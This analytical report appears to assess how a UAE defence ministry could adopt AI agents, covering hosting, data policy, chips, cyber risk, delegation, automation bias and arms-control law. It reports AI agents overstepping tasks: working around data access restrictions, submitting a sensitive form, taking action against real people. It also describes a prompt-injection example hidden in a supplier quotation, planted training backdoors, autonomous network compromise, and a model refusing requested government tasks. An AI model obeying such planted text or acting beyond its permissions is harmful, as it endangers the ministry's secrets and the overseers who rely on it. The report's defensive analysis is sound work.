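| Computing hardware | The data centre's owner, the chip maker, and the US government through export licences | Bomb the building, cut its power, or tamper with equipment before delivery |
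| Model | The developer, through training, updates and contract terms | Plant hidden behaviour during training, or steal the model file |
| Connecting software | The ministry, or the contractor that wrote it | Take over the agent's account, or trick the agent into misusing it |

Armed forces usually keep secret data on separate networks with no connection to the internet. To bring in outside information, they can use a data diode, a device with a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other. A supplier's price list, for example, can travel through it to the secret network, but no data can go back through it.

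The gearbox order still has to reach the supplier, which is on the internet. An officer could check the order, remove the names of the unit and the exercise it is preparing for, and then release it. Each such check reduces the advantage of using an agent.

### Three hosting arrangements

The ministry could send requests to a foreign company's model in that company's cloud, have a foreign model hosted in the UAE, or run a downloadable or Emirati model itself.

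| | Foreign cloud | Foreign model hosted in the UAE | Model run by the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The best public models | The best models, if the developer agrees to supply them | About three months behind the best, or more |
| Secrecy | Requests leave the country | Data stay in the country, but foreign staff may have access | Data can stay on the ministry's own network |
| Updates | Immediate, sometimes whether the customer wants them or not | As the contract provides | The ministry tests and installs them |
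| Dependence | The developer or its government can stop the service at once | They can withhold updates and support | The ministry still needs imported chips and new models to download |

Encryption protects a request on its way to a foreign cloud, but the model there usually has to process it as readable text. Requests that are harmless individually can be revealing together. If staff ask about the weight limits of 20 bridges on one road, someone who sees all the requests can guess where heavy vehicles will go. A foreign cloud is therefore a poor choice for planning, though it works well for tasks such as translating newspapers or drafting job advertisements.

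Foreign engineers might run a system "hosted in the UAE" by connecting to its servers from abroad, or Emirati officers might run a sealed copy, supplied by the developer, on an isolated network. In the first case, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 could also matter, because it lets US authorities require American providers to hand over data they control, even when the data are abroad. A contract that promises only to store data in the UAE would not prevent such a demand. FedAI's partners include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, so the federal government may well use some form of local hosting by foreign companies.

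Running a downloadable (open-weight) model gives the ministry the most control. Nobody can withdraw a copy the ministry already has, and the ministry can retrain it on Emirati equipment and Arabic military terms. But the ministry needs its own engineers to test it, keep it running and repair it, even at night.

#### How far behind downloadable models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open-weight model lags by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

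Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete, and judged that either kind of model could handle tasks of under eight hours. Comparing supplier offers or drafting a transport plan normally takes a person less than a day, so the lag would matter little for much of the ministry's probable work.

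How often the ministry updates its model could matter more than whether the model is open or closed. Raschka measured a gap of 64 days when Kimi's developer published the model in early November, and the gap grew by 29 days over the next 29 days. A model on an isolated network falls behind in the same way until someone replaces it. If the ministry installed the best closed model once a year, its model would be six months behind on average. If it instead installed an open model that was three months behind and replaced it every two months, the average would be four months. Assuming steady progress and a suitable new release each time, a ministry with a fast testing team could do better with open models, the weaker kind.

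The leading open model, Kimi, is Chinese, which is a problem for a ministry that works closely with the US military. Running Kimi on an isolated network would stop it from sending data to China, but would not remove any behaviour that someone had planted in training, such as giving poor advice whenever a prompt mentions a particular ship. Testing can find some planted behaviour, but testers have to guess what triggers it. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data, so buyers cannot simply check what went into them. American officers might also refuse to connect their systems to a network that runs Kimi, which could affect Task Force Talon Synapse. Using Ergo would avoid that objection but take another three months.

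The UAE has its own models. TII has published the downloadable Falcon family since 2023, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model, in September 2025. Kimi led all open-weight models on the index that Raschka used, so downloadable Emirati models are presumably more than 93 days behind, though it is unclear how much more. They may still be better at Emirati Arabic or at narrow tasks for which their makers have good data.

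Models from Emirati developers can also depend on foreign technology. The first version of K2 Think, for example, was built on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A ministry that wanted a fully national model would have to check where the base model, training data and chips came from, as well as who developed it.

The best choice is probably a mix of systems, with a foreign cloud for public material, a locally hosted model for ordinary office work, and a model under the ministry's own control for anything secret. This costs more than one system for everybody, and it works only if staff don't paste secret text into a less secure model to get better answers.

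### Sharing data across government

The government services data sharing policy, which the Cabinet approved on 23 April, is based on the principle that the government should collect data once and use them securely in several places. If a citizen tells one office that she has moved, the others should get her new address from the official record instead of asking her again. According to Dubai Media Office, the policy covers federal bodies, local bodies and the private sector, and sets rules for governance, privacy and information security.

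A single official record helps an AI agent more than it helps a human clerk. A clerk who finds two addresses for one person can call and ask, but an agent may pick one and carry on. However, a single mistake in that record, or a single deliberate change by an attacker, reaches every office that relies on it.

Defence secrecy rules follow nearly the opposite principle. A person normally gets secret information only if they have clearance and need it for their job, and the officer who collected it may have to approve each new use. Records that are harmless alone can also become secret when combined. For example, a fuel company's record of diesel delivered to a base, a caterer's record of meals supplied and a hospital's record of 40 beds kept free could together reveal that a brigade is about to move.

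The practical solution is for the ministry to receive more data than it shares. For example, it could use civil records of a recruit's address and qualifications but tell civilian bodies only the dates when the recruit is unavailable for work. Those dates would still reveal something about military activity if 2,000 people became unavailable on the same day.

No published text establishes whether defence is exempt from the policy. The Dubai Media Office's summary contains no exception for the Ministry of Defence, but the policy's title refers to data on government services. That would cover an application to join the armed forces much more naturally than the location of a radar, so the policy most likely applies to the ministry's dealings with the public but not to its operational data.

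The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority may have to settle such questions, since it has taken over the UAE Data Office. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* expects the Authority to develop standards for data access and cybersecurity. A civilian regulator would need staff with military clearance to inspect how the ministry applies them.

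### Chips and data centres

Whichever model it chooses, the ministry will probably run it on American-designed chips. Exporters need a US government licence to send the most advanced ones to the UAE. In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Some members of Congress opposed the further loosening of the controls in July 2026, so a later administration or Congress could tighten them again.

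Export controls give Washington influence over the systems, but they take effect more slowly than a cloud cutoff. A cloud company can block a customer in minutes, whereas chips already in Abu Dhabi keep working after an export licence expires. The ministry would feel the loss gradually, as chips failed and newer models needed more memory than the old chips had. It could reduce the risk by keeping spare chips.

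Running a model for a headquarters needs far fewer chips than the UAE's plans might suggest. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, which is too much for one current chip but fits on a single large server. A few such servers might be enough for a headquarters. Training a leading model from scratch, or running agents for the whole federal government, would take far more.

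Those larger needs are part of the reason for the country's huge data centres. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus there with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE. The campus would make computing power plentiful in the country, but a ministry that rented space there would be in buildings where American companies run some of the equipment under American export conditions. That would not be sovereign infrastructure in the strict sense, which requires the state to have both legal and physical control.

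Large data centres are hard to hide, and Iran has already hit American data processing facilities in the UAE. Several small server rooms on different bases would be less efficient than one campus, but a single missile could not destroy them all.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also use training to limit what a model does, and those limits remain wherever the model runs. They were central to a dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

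Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) notes that officials more often apply this label to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments. On 6 March the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

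The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation already under way, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

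The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority thought the effect on the buyer was enough. Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people, not open contract terms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, shares the concern and argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to put pressure on suppliers.

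A month earlier, however, CCIA reports that a federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) advises AI companies to treat the dispute as a warning about government contracts in general.

Whatever the legal outcome, the buyer's practical concern applies in Abu Dhabi too. An air-defence officer who asks a model to rank incoming missiles can't wait while lawyers decide whether the contract allows it. The Emirati ministry would also have less influence over its supplier than the Pentagon did, because it is a smaller customer and the supplier is subject to US law. The US government could forbid a use that the supplier was willing to allow.

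As simple precautions, the ministry could list the permitted uses in the contract, test the model on realistic versions of those tasks before buying it, and keep a second model ready. The Pentagon's deadline suggests that replacing a model across a large organisation can take around six months, though replacement will be faster if the connecting software works with more than one model. The ministry could train unwanted refusals out of a downloadable model, but some refusals are useful, such as those that stop a careless or disloyal employee from getting help with a biological weapon.

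### What AI can now do to a network

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of its hardest simulated attack on a company network. The network, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two newest large models compromised it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

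The institute had spent five months on the network, with help from the security company SpecterOps, and had expected it to hold out for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

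The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). A good security team might notice an intruder during those 15 hours. But a failure rate of 50% or even 90% would not deter a hostile state when each attempt costs less than $200, provided the failures didn't expose it.

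Safeguards on AI models will not protect the ministry for long, because an attacker can remove them from a downloadable model. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for hacking, the Chinese GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking around May or June 2027, well before the federal deadline of April 2028.

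So far most attackers have used simpler methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The ministry would therefore still gain a lot from ordinary measures such as better passwords and prompt updates.

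Isolated networks are hard to update quickly because staff often test each update and carry it in by hand. A published fix also shows attackers where the weakness was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install updates within hours. A secret network is already isolated from the internet, but a monthly update schedule leaves known weaknesses unfixed for weeks, and anyone who does get in could exploit them.

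### Why an agent is a new way in

An attacker can sometimes take control of an agent without breaking into any system, by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. Security specialists call this prompt injection. For example, somebody could hide an instruction in a supplier's quotation for gearboxes, in white text on the white page, for any AI that reads it to attach the current stock list to its reply. This can work because a language model receives both its orders and the document as text, and can treat text in the document as an order.

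The harm depends on the agent's permissions. A chatbot that can only summarise the quotation might produce a bad summary, but an agent that can read the stock database and send email might tell an enemy how many armoured vehicles are waiting for parts. No password would have leaked, and the logs would show an authorised account sending an ordinary message to a known supplier.

Agents can also overstep without any attacker. In August the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its own tests used their internet access to take action against real people, far beyond their task. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real outside systems during security tests over the summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts that in most cases the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords. An agent inside a ministry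 would probably come across old passwords too, in emails and shared folders.

Before resuming its riskiest tests, the AI Security Institute tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and the environment they run in. The institute acknowledges in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that work remains. These changes would suit a ministry because none relies on the model behaving well.

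The most useful defence for the gearbox agent is to divide its job in two. One model could read suppliers' documents without access to the stock database or the ability to send anything. It would fill in a form with the part number, price and delivery date, and ordinary software would reject anything that didn't fit, such as a paragraph of text in the price box. A separate agent would use the form to prepare the order. A dishonest supplier could still give a false price, but could no longer give the second agent instructions.

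Limits on the ordering account would contain most of the remaining risk. The software could let the account order only from registered suppliers and spend no more than 20,000 dirhams a day without an officer's approval. An attacker who fully controlled the agent could then waste at most 20,000 dirhams before the next day's check. The account should also have its own password, which expires when the job ends. The logs should be stored on a computer the agent can't reach, so that it can't alter them.

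## Who decides and who answers for errors

A daily spending limit caps what an agent can waste, but someone still has to set the limit and answer for the result. Emirati officials have made several general statements about people and AI since January 2026, but these are inconsistent, and none assigns a particular decision to anyone.

### What officials have said

When Sheikh Mohammed announced the federal programme in April, he said its aim was "autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office, he said AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He also called AI a partner that would "support decisions", which is a much smaller role. His statement that "people come first" was about improving lives and unlocking potential, and he did not reserve any decisions for people.

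By August the emphasis had changed. Federal officials launched the programme's strategy track under the principle "human leads, AI enables", which *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* attributes to Huda Al Hashimi, the Deputy Minister of Cabinet Affairs for Strategic Affairs. The article does not explain what leading involves, so the phrase could describe an official who signs whatever an agent drafts or one who rewrites every page.

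Major General Mubarak Saeed Al Jabri spoke for the armed forces when he opened the International Defence Conference in Abu Dhabi on 19 January. He said that service members bring "context, moral clarity, and accountability" to AI military operations, and that the use of AI in defence would continue to "reflect our values and our humanity as a nation". Both quotations come from the organiser's account, ADNEC Group's *International Defence Conference 2026 Kicks Off at ADNEC Centre Abu Dhabi* (2026). *Highlighting Autonomy and Global Security Transformation*, in the magazine Al Jundi, paraphrases him as reaffirming a commitment to "ethical standards". Neither account lists any standards.

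Al Jabri is probably the head of the office that oversees the April package. ADNEC Group calls him the Assistant Minister of State for Digital Transformation, Technology and Artificial Intelligence, which matches the office's name exactly. *International Defence Conference begins in Abu Dhabi with focus on intelligent autonomy* (Alzaabi, 2026) gives the same title. Both sources spell his name Aljaberi, and Al Jundi calls him an assistant undersecretary. A year earlier, according to Dubai Media Office, he was deputy chairman of the committee that organised the IDEX and NAVDEX arms exhibitions. A serving general who speaks for "our armed forces" is unlikely to work for the civilian AI minister, so the office almost certainly belongs to the defence side of government. Someone else may have taken over the post between January and April.

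The April order has the most practical force of these statements because it sets a deadline and the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. No published penalty applies to a minister whose staff let the AI lead. Readers could easily mistake Al Jabri's sentence about what people contribute for a promise that a person will approve each action. In the same speech, he called for "rapid acquisition" because autonomous systems evolve "in months, not decades".

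More detailed principles may follow for civilian work. In October the UAE and the World Economic Forum opened a dialogue on how governments should use agentic AI in strategic planning, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era*. The article does not mention defence.

### Four levels of delegation

"Human leads" is hard to apply because a person and a machine can divide a job in several ways. The table gives hypothetical examples of four levels of delegation for four military tasks.

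| Task | Advise | Act after approval | Act unless stopped | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Suggests points to include | Writes the report and files it once an officer signs | Files it at 17:00 unless an officer objects | Writes and files it |
| Ordering parts | Warns that stock is low | Prepares the order and sends it once a storekeeper agrees | Sends the order in an hour unless someone cancels it | Orders whenever stock is low |
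| Allocating units | Lists the units that are free | Drafts the orders and issues them once a commander signs | Issues the orders in ten minutes unless a commander stops them | Issues the orders |
| Selecting a target | Marks possible targets on a map | Prepares the attack and carries it out once an officer approves | Attacks after a countdown unless an officer stops it | Attacks |

Press reports of the ministry's announcement do not mention autonomous weapons or targets. The table's bottom row covers them because some products on sale in Abu Dhabi involve them, and because errors matter most there. Al Jabri did tell the January conference that the UAE was developing counter-drone systems on vehicles "equipped with autonomous aircraft", but he did not say whether those aircraft choose what to attack.

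How much an agent should decide alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone would notice it, and whether they could undo it. By that test, an agent could order tyres within a spending limit without approval. A commander should sign off on unit allocations, since a unit in the wrong place may leave a gap that nobody sees until an enemy uses it. Reports can also do harm, because a summary that omits a warning can mislead everyone who plans from it.

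"Act unless stopped" is the easiest level to misjudge. It gives people real control only if they are watching, understand the proposed action and have time to object. An officer can do that with one countdown on the screen, but not with 40 at three in the morning. The system is then in effect acting alone, although the ministry could still describe it as under human supervision.

### Errors in long tasks

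Small error rates add up in the long jobs that suit agents best. Suppose an agent organises a convoy in 20 steps, such as finding working trucks, checking drivers' hours and booking fuel, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If a mistake in one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another, the agent has about an 82% chance of getting all 20 steps right (0.99^20). At 95% a step, the chance falls to about 36%.

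Checks between steps improve this but take time. The next table assumes that the agent takes ten seconds per step and an officer takes two minutes per check. The officer catches 90% of errors when checking a single step, 80% of faulty blocks when checking five steps together, and half of faulty plans when checking all 20 steps at the end. Someone corrects everything the officer catches. These rates are invented, and the times exclude corrections.

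| Checks | Plans fully right at 99% a step | Plans fully right at 95% a step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 36% | 3 min 20 s |
| One at the end | 91% | 68% | 5 min 20 s |
| After every five steps | 96% | 83% | 11 min 20 s |
| After every step | 98% | 90% | 43 min 20 s |

With the better agent, going from four checks to 20 takes the officer 32 more minutes and gains two percentage points. Improving the agent from 95% to 99% per step gains more than that at every level of checking, and takes no more of the officer's time.

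Frequent checks do better in this example only because of the assumption that short blocks are easier to check. If the officer also caught 80% of faulty plans at the end, a single final check would make 96% of plans right too. Early checks would still matter for steps that nobody can undo. For example, if the agent sent a fuel order at step eight and the tankers have left, a final check comes too late. The best place for a check is therefore just before an irreversible step.

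Errors are seldom independent. If most of them came from one outdated map, they might be concentrated in the plans that used it, so more than 82% of plans could be fully correct at the same error rate per step. A second AI model that checked those plans against the same map would miss these errors too. The simple calculation also leaves out agents' ability to detect and correct some of their own mistakes. Ordinary software can catch others almost instantly, such as a plan that calls for more than a depot has in stock.

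### Trusting the machine too much

The table also assumes that the officer stays alert. With an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step, about 19 of every 20 five-step blocks contain no error, so the officer will nearly always find nothing wrong and approve. After a few weeks, many people would start to skim. If the officer's catch rate fell from 80% of faulty blocks to 20%, the share of fully correct plans would fall from 96% to 85%, which is barely better than with no checks, and the checks would still take eight minutes.

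Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. Al Jundi reported that two industry speakers raised the problem at the January conference. John Nicholson, a retired general who runs Lockheed Martin's business in the Middle East, said continuous training was necessary to avoid an "illusion of certainty". Anastasia McAllister, a technical director at the drone maker General Atomics, said people would not simply press an "approve" button "without meaningful operational training".

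Both work for companies that sell military systems, so they had little reason to exaggerate the danger. But they were giving opinions, and the account of the conference contains no measurements of how often officers accept bad advice. One reason officers might accept it is that the mistakes can be subtle, as they were in the US Air Force's planning experiments. An officer skimming a plan would notice an aircraft sent to the wrong country but would probably miss one with the wrong sensor.

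The ministry could measure the problem in its own exercises by having trainers put ten recommendations they know to be wrong among 200 good ones and count how many the staff reject. If the staff caught only three, more approval buttons would not help, but fewer decisions per shift might, as might having officers write down their own answer before seeing the system's. The trainers should also count the good recommendations the staff reject, because people can trust a system too little, as the US Navy crew did when it ignored maintenance alerts.

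### Agents that go beyond their task

Actions that nobody asked an AI system to take are harder to plan for than calculation errors. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions on access to data.

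Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to send a local police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it might have information on the case. The tip had no name or contact details.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed over the summer. They happened during the company's tests and internal use, so they do not show how often a customer's agent would do the same. Still, the company that built the models did not prevent these actions, and a ministry that buys a model will usually know less about it than its developer does. The actions did not require malice or hacking, and they included submitting a form, which a government's AI agent would do routinely.

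Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing. A defence ministry would need similar arrangements before its first incident. If an AI procurement agent sent a false customs declaration to another country, someone at the ministry would have to notice, stop the agent, tell the foreign government and find out what else it had sent.

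### Who would answer for a mistake

At the January conference, Najwa Aaraj, who runs the Technology Innovation Institute, gave the clearest answer on responsibility. She said that "AI will not replace the commander", who "remains responsible for decisions and risks". This follows ordinary military practice, in which commanders answer for what their staff do. However, Aaraj does not set the ministry's policy, and her institute's technology goes into defence products.

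The rule is hard to apply when several parties contribute to an error, because each could reasonably blame another. Suppose a system recommends moving an air-defence unit because an old record lists a broken launcher as working. The commander signs the order, and a drone gets through. The maintenance unit also contributed by keeping a bad record, the supplier by providing software that did not flag the record's age, and the overseeing office by deciding that one signature was enough.

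Human control means that a responsible person can understand, approve, stop and answer for what a system does. To ensure this, the ministry would have to divide these duties in advance. It could name one officer for each system, with the power to switch it off, and make the overseeing office answer for how much it chose to delegate. It would also have to keep an exact record of what the commander's screen showed, because an inquiry could not otherwise tell whether the commander ignored a warning or never received one.

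Blaming the commander for everything would be simple but unfair, and could make the systems less safe. An officer who expects punishment for every bad approval has a reason to hide near misses, which can reveal that a system needs repair before anyone is harmed.

### The UAE's position on autonomous weapons

International law already applies to AI in war. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that the UN Charter, human rights law and international humanitarian law cover autonomous weapons. Humanitarian law obliges armed forces to distinguish between civilians and fighters whatever equipment they use. The UAE is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful but does not require them to publish the review.

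The UAE has committed itself to little beyond this. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2023). The UAE abstained, as did China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A government might abstain because it dislikes the wording, wants to keep its options open, or prefers to discuss the subject elsewhere.

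That vote is three years old, and the UAE's position may have changed. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, but these totals do not show how the UAE voted.

A separate UN resolution in December 2025 dealt with military AI in general. It passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The UAE was not among the ten countries that opposed the text or abstained, and only 16 of the 193 members did not vote, so it probably voted in favour. If so, it differed from the United States, which voted against, and from Saudi Arabia, which abstained. Support would have committed it to little, because the text only set up informal discussions in Geneva.

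The country has said little about this in public. In its speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 14 October, the United Arab Emirates (2025) discussed nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, space, and the role of women and young people, but did not mention autonomous weapons or military AI. It aligned itself with the statements of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the Arab Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, so it may have left the subject to them.

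Countries have also spent years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using a draft text as the basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). No Emirati statement on the draft has been found.

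The talks ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributed the outcome to American opposition, and noted that the agreement did not settle whether future measures would be legally binding. The federal agentic AI programme is due to reach its target in April 2028, so the UAE will probably have made most of its choices about AI agents in government before there is a weapons treaty.

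Governments have also drawn up voluntary declarations on military AI, including one that the United States launched in 2023. The UAE's UN votes do not show whether it endorses them. Endorsement would be a political promise without legal force, but outsiders could then compare the ministry's conduct with what the UAE had endorsed.

National rules could be stricter than any of this. Al Jabri does not cite an Emirati law or regulation on AI in defence in his published remarks, and the data policies the Cabinet approved in April concern government services. The armed forces may have classified rules on when a person must approve an action. Such rules can control what officers do, but the public can't use them to hold anyone to account.

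### Who can inspect the systems

The bodies known to review the ministry's work are mostly part of the same chain of command. In June, the Defence Council reviewed programmes to develop the defence system, according to Dubai Media Office. The Minister of Defence chairs the council and its members include the people who run those programmes, so members can ask well-informed questions, but the council is not independent.

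The new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is a better candidate because it is outside the ministry, but its powers over defence are unclear. It might inspect the ministry's payroll agents but have no access to classified planning software.

The UAE also has a state audit body and the Federal National Council, a partly elected, mainly advisory assembly. Press reports on the April package do not mention an oversight role for either. CENTCOM described the job of Task Force Talon Synapse as speeding up the development of military AI, which is not an inspection role. The task force's American partners may see some Emirati systems from the inside, but the ministry would decide what they see.

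Outside inspection can be useful, as GAO showed when its audit of predictive maintenance found that most of the US military services could not prove their savings. The UAE could do something similar without publishing secrets. A small team of cleared auditors, reporting to someone other than the Minister of Defence, could publish how many systems it had examined, how many had a named responsible officer and how many had failed their tests.

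### Speed and approval under attack

The argument for acting quickly is strongest in air defence, and the UAE has had to defend itself against missiles and drones this year. Brigadier General Khamis Al Kaabi, the ministry's director of capability development, told the January conference that "decisions will be made in seconds, not minutes or hours". Al Jundi reported that he also said people would remain at the centre, but it is difficult to combine this with such fast decisions when many targets arrive together.

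Suppose radar detects 60 drones 30 kilometres from a city, flying towards it at 180 kilometres an hour. They will arrive in ten minutes. Even if interceptors reached their targets instantly, an officer who needs 30 seconds to approve each interception could approve only 20 in that time, and the other 40 drones would reach the city.

People who favour human approval can answer that three officers would be enough for all 60, or that one officer could approve the whole group. Supporters of automation would reply that separate officers might send two interceptors at the same drone and none at its neighbour, and that ballistic missiles leave far less time. They could add that an officer who approves in 30 seconds, relying on the machine's own display, is hardly making an independent judgement. Individual approval is also becoming harder as equipment changes. Khaled Al Zaabi of EDGE said at the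 conference that AI would let smaller teams control large fleets, which would leave each person with more decisions to make.

The main argument for slower approval is the risk of shooting at the wrong aircraft. The UAE has some of the world's busiest airports. If software wrongly labelled one civilian flight in 10,000 as a threat, and 1,000 such flights crossed the airspace it monitored each day, it would mislabel one about every ten days. An officer with two minutes could compare the aircraft's track with the flight schedule or call air traffic control.

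In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew made that decision under pressure after mistaking the airliner for a fighter. Some of them reported that it was descending, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Human approval did not prevent the attack, and a system that acted on the altitude data alone might have done better. But an automatic system can also be wrong, and it would repeat its mistake with every similar aircraft until somebody stopped it.

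A reasonable compromise is for people to make the slow decisions before the attack. A commander could authorise automatic interception for two hours, in a zone closed to civilian flights, against objects that match known missiles or drones, with a limit on the number of interceptors. An officer would monitor the system and could stop it. This arrangement is weak in that it depends on the commander having foreseen the situation. For example, an airliner with a failed radio might stray into the closed zone, which is a reason to keep the authorisation short and to exclude anything the size and speed of an airliner.

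Unlike missile defence, most of the work the ministry announced in April seldom requires an answer within seconds. An officer can usually take two minutes to check a parts order, a repair forecast or a plan for next month's exercise. Missile attacks justify fast automation for interceptors, but they are a poor reason to let an agent reassign a brigade's fuel without a signature.
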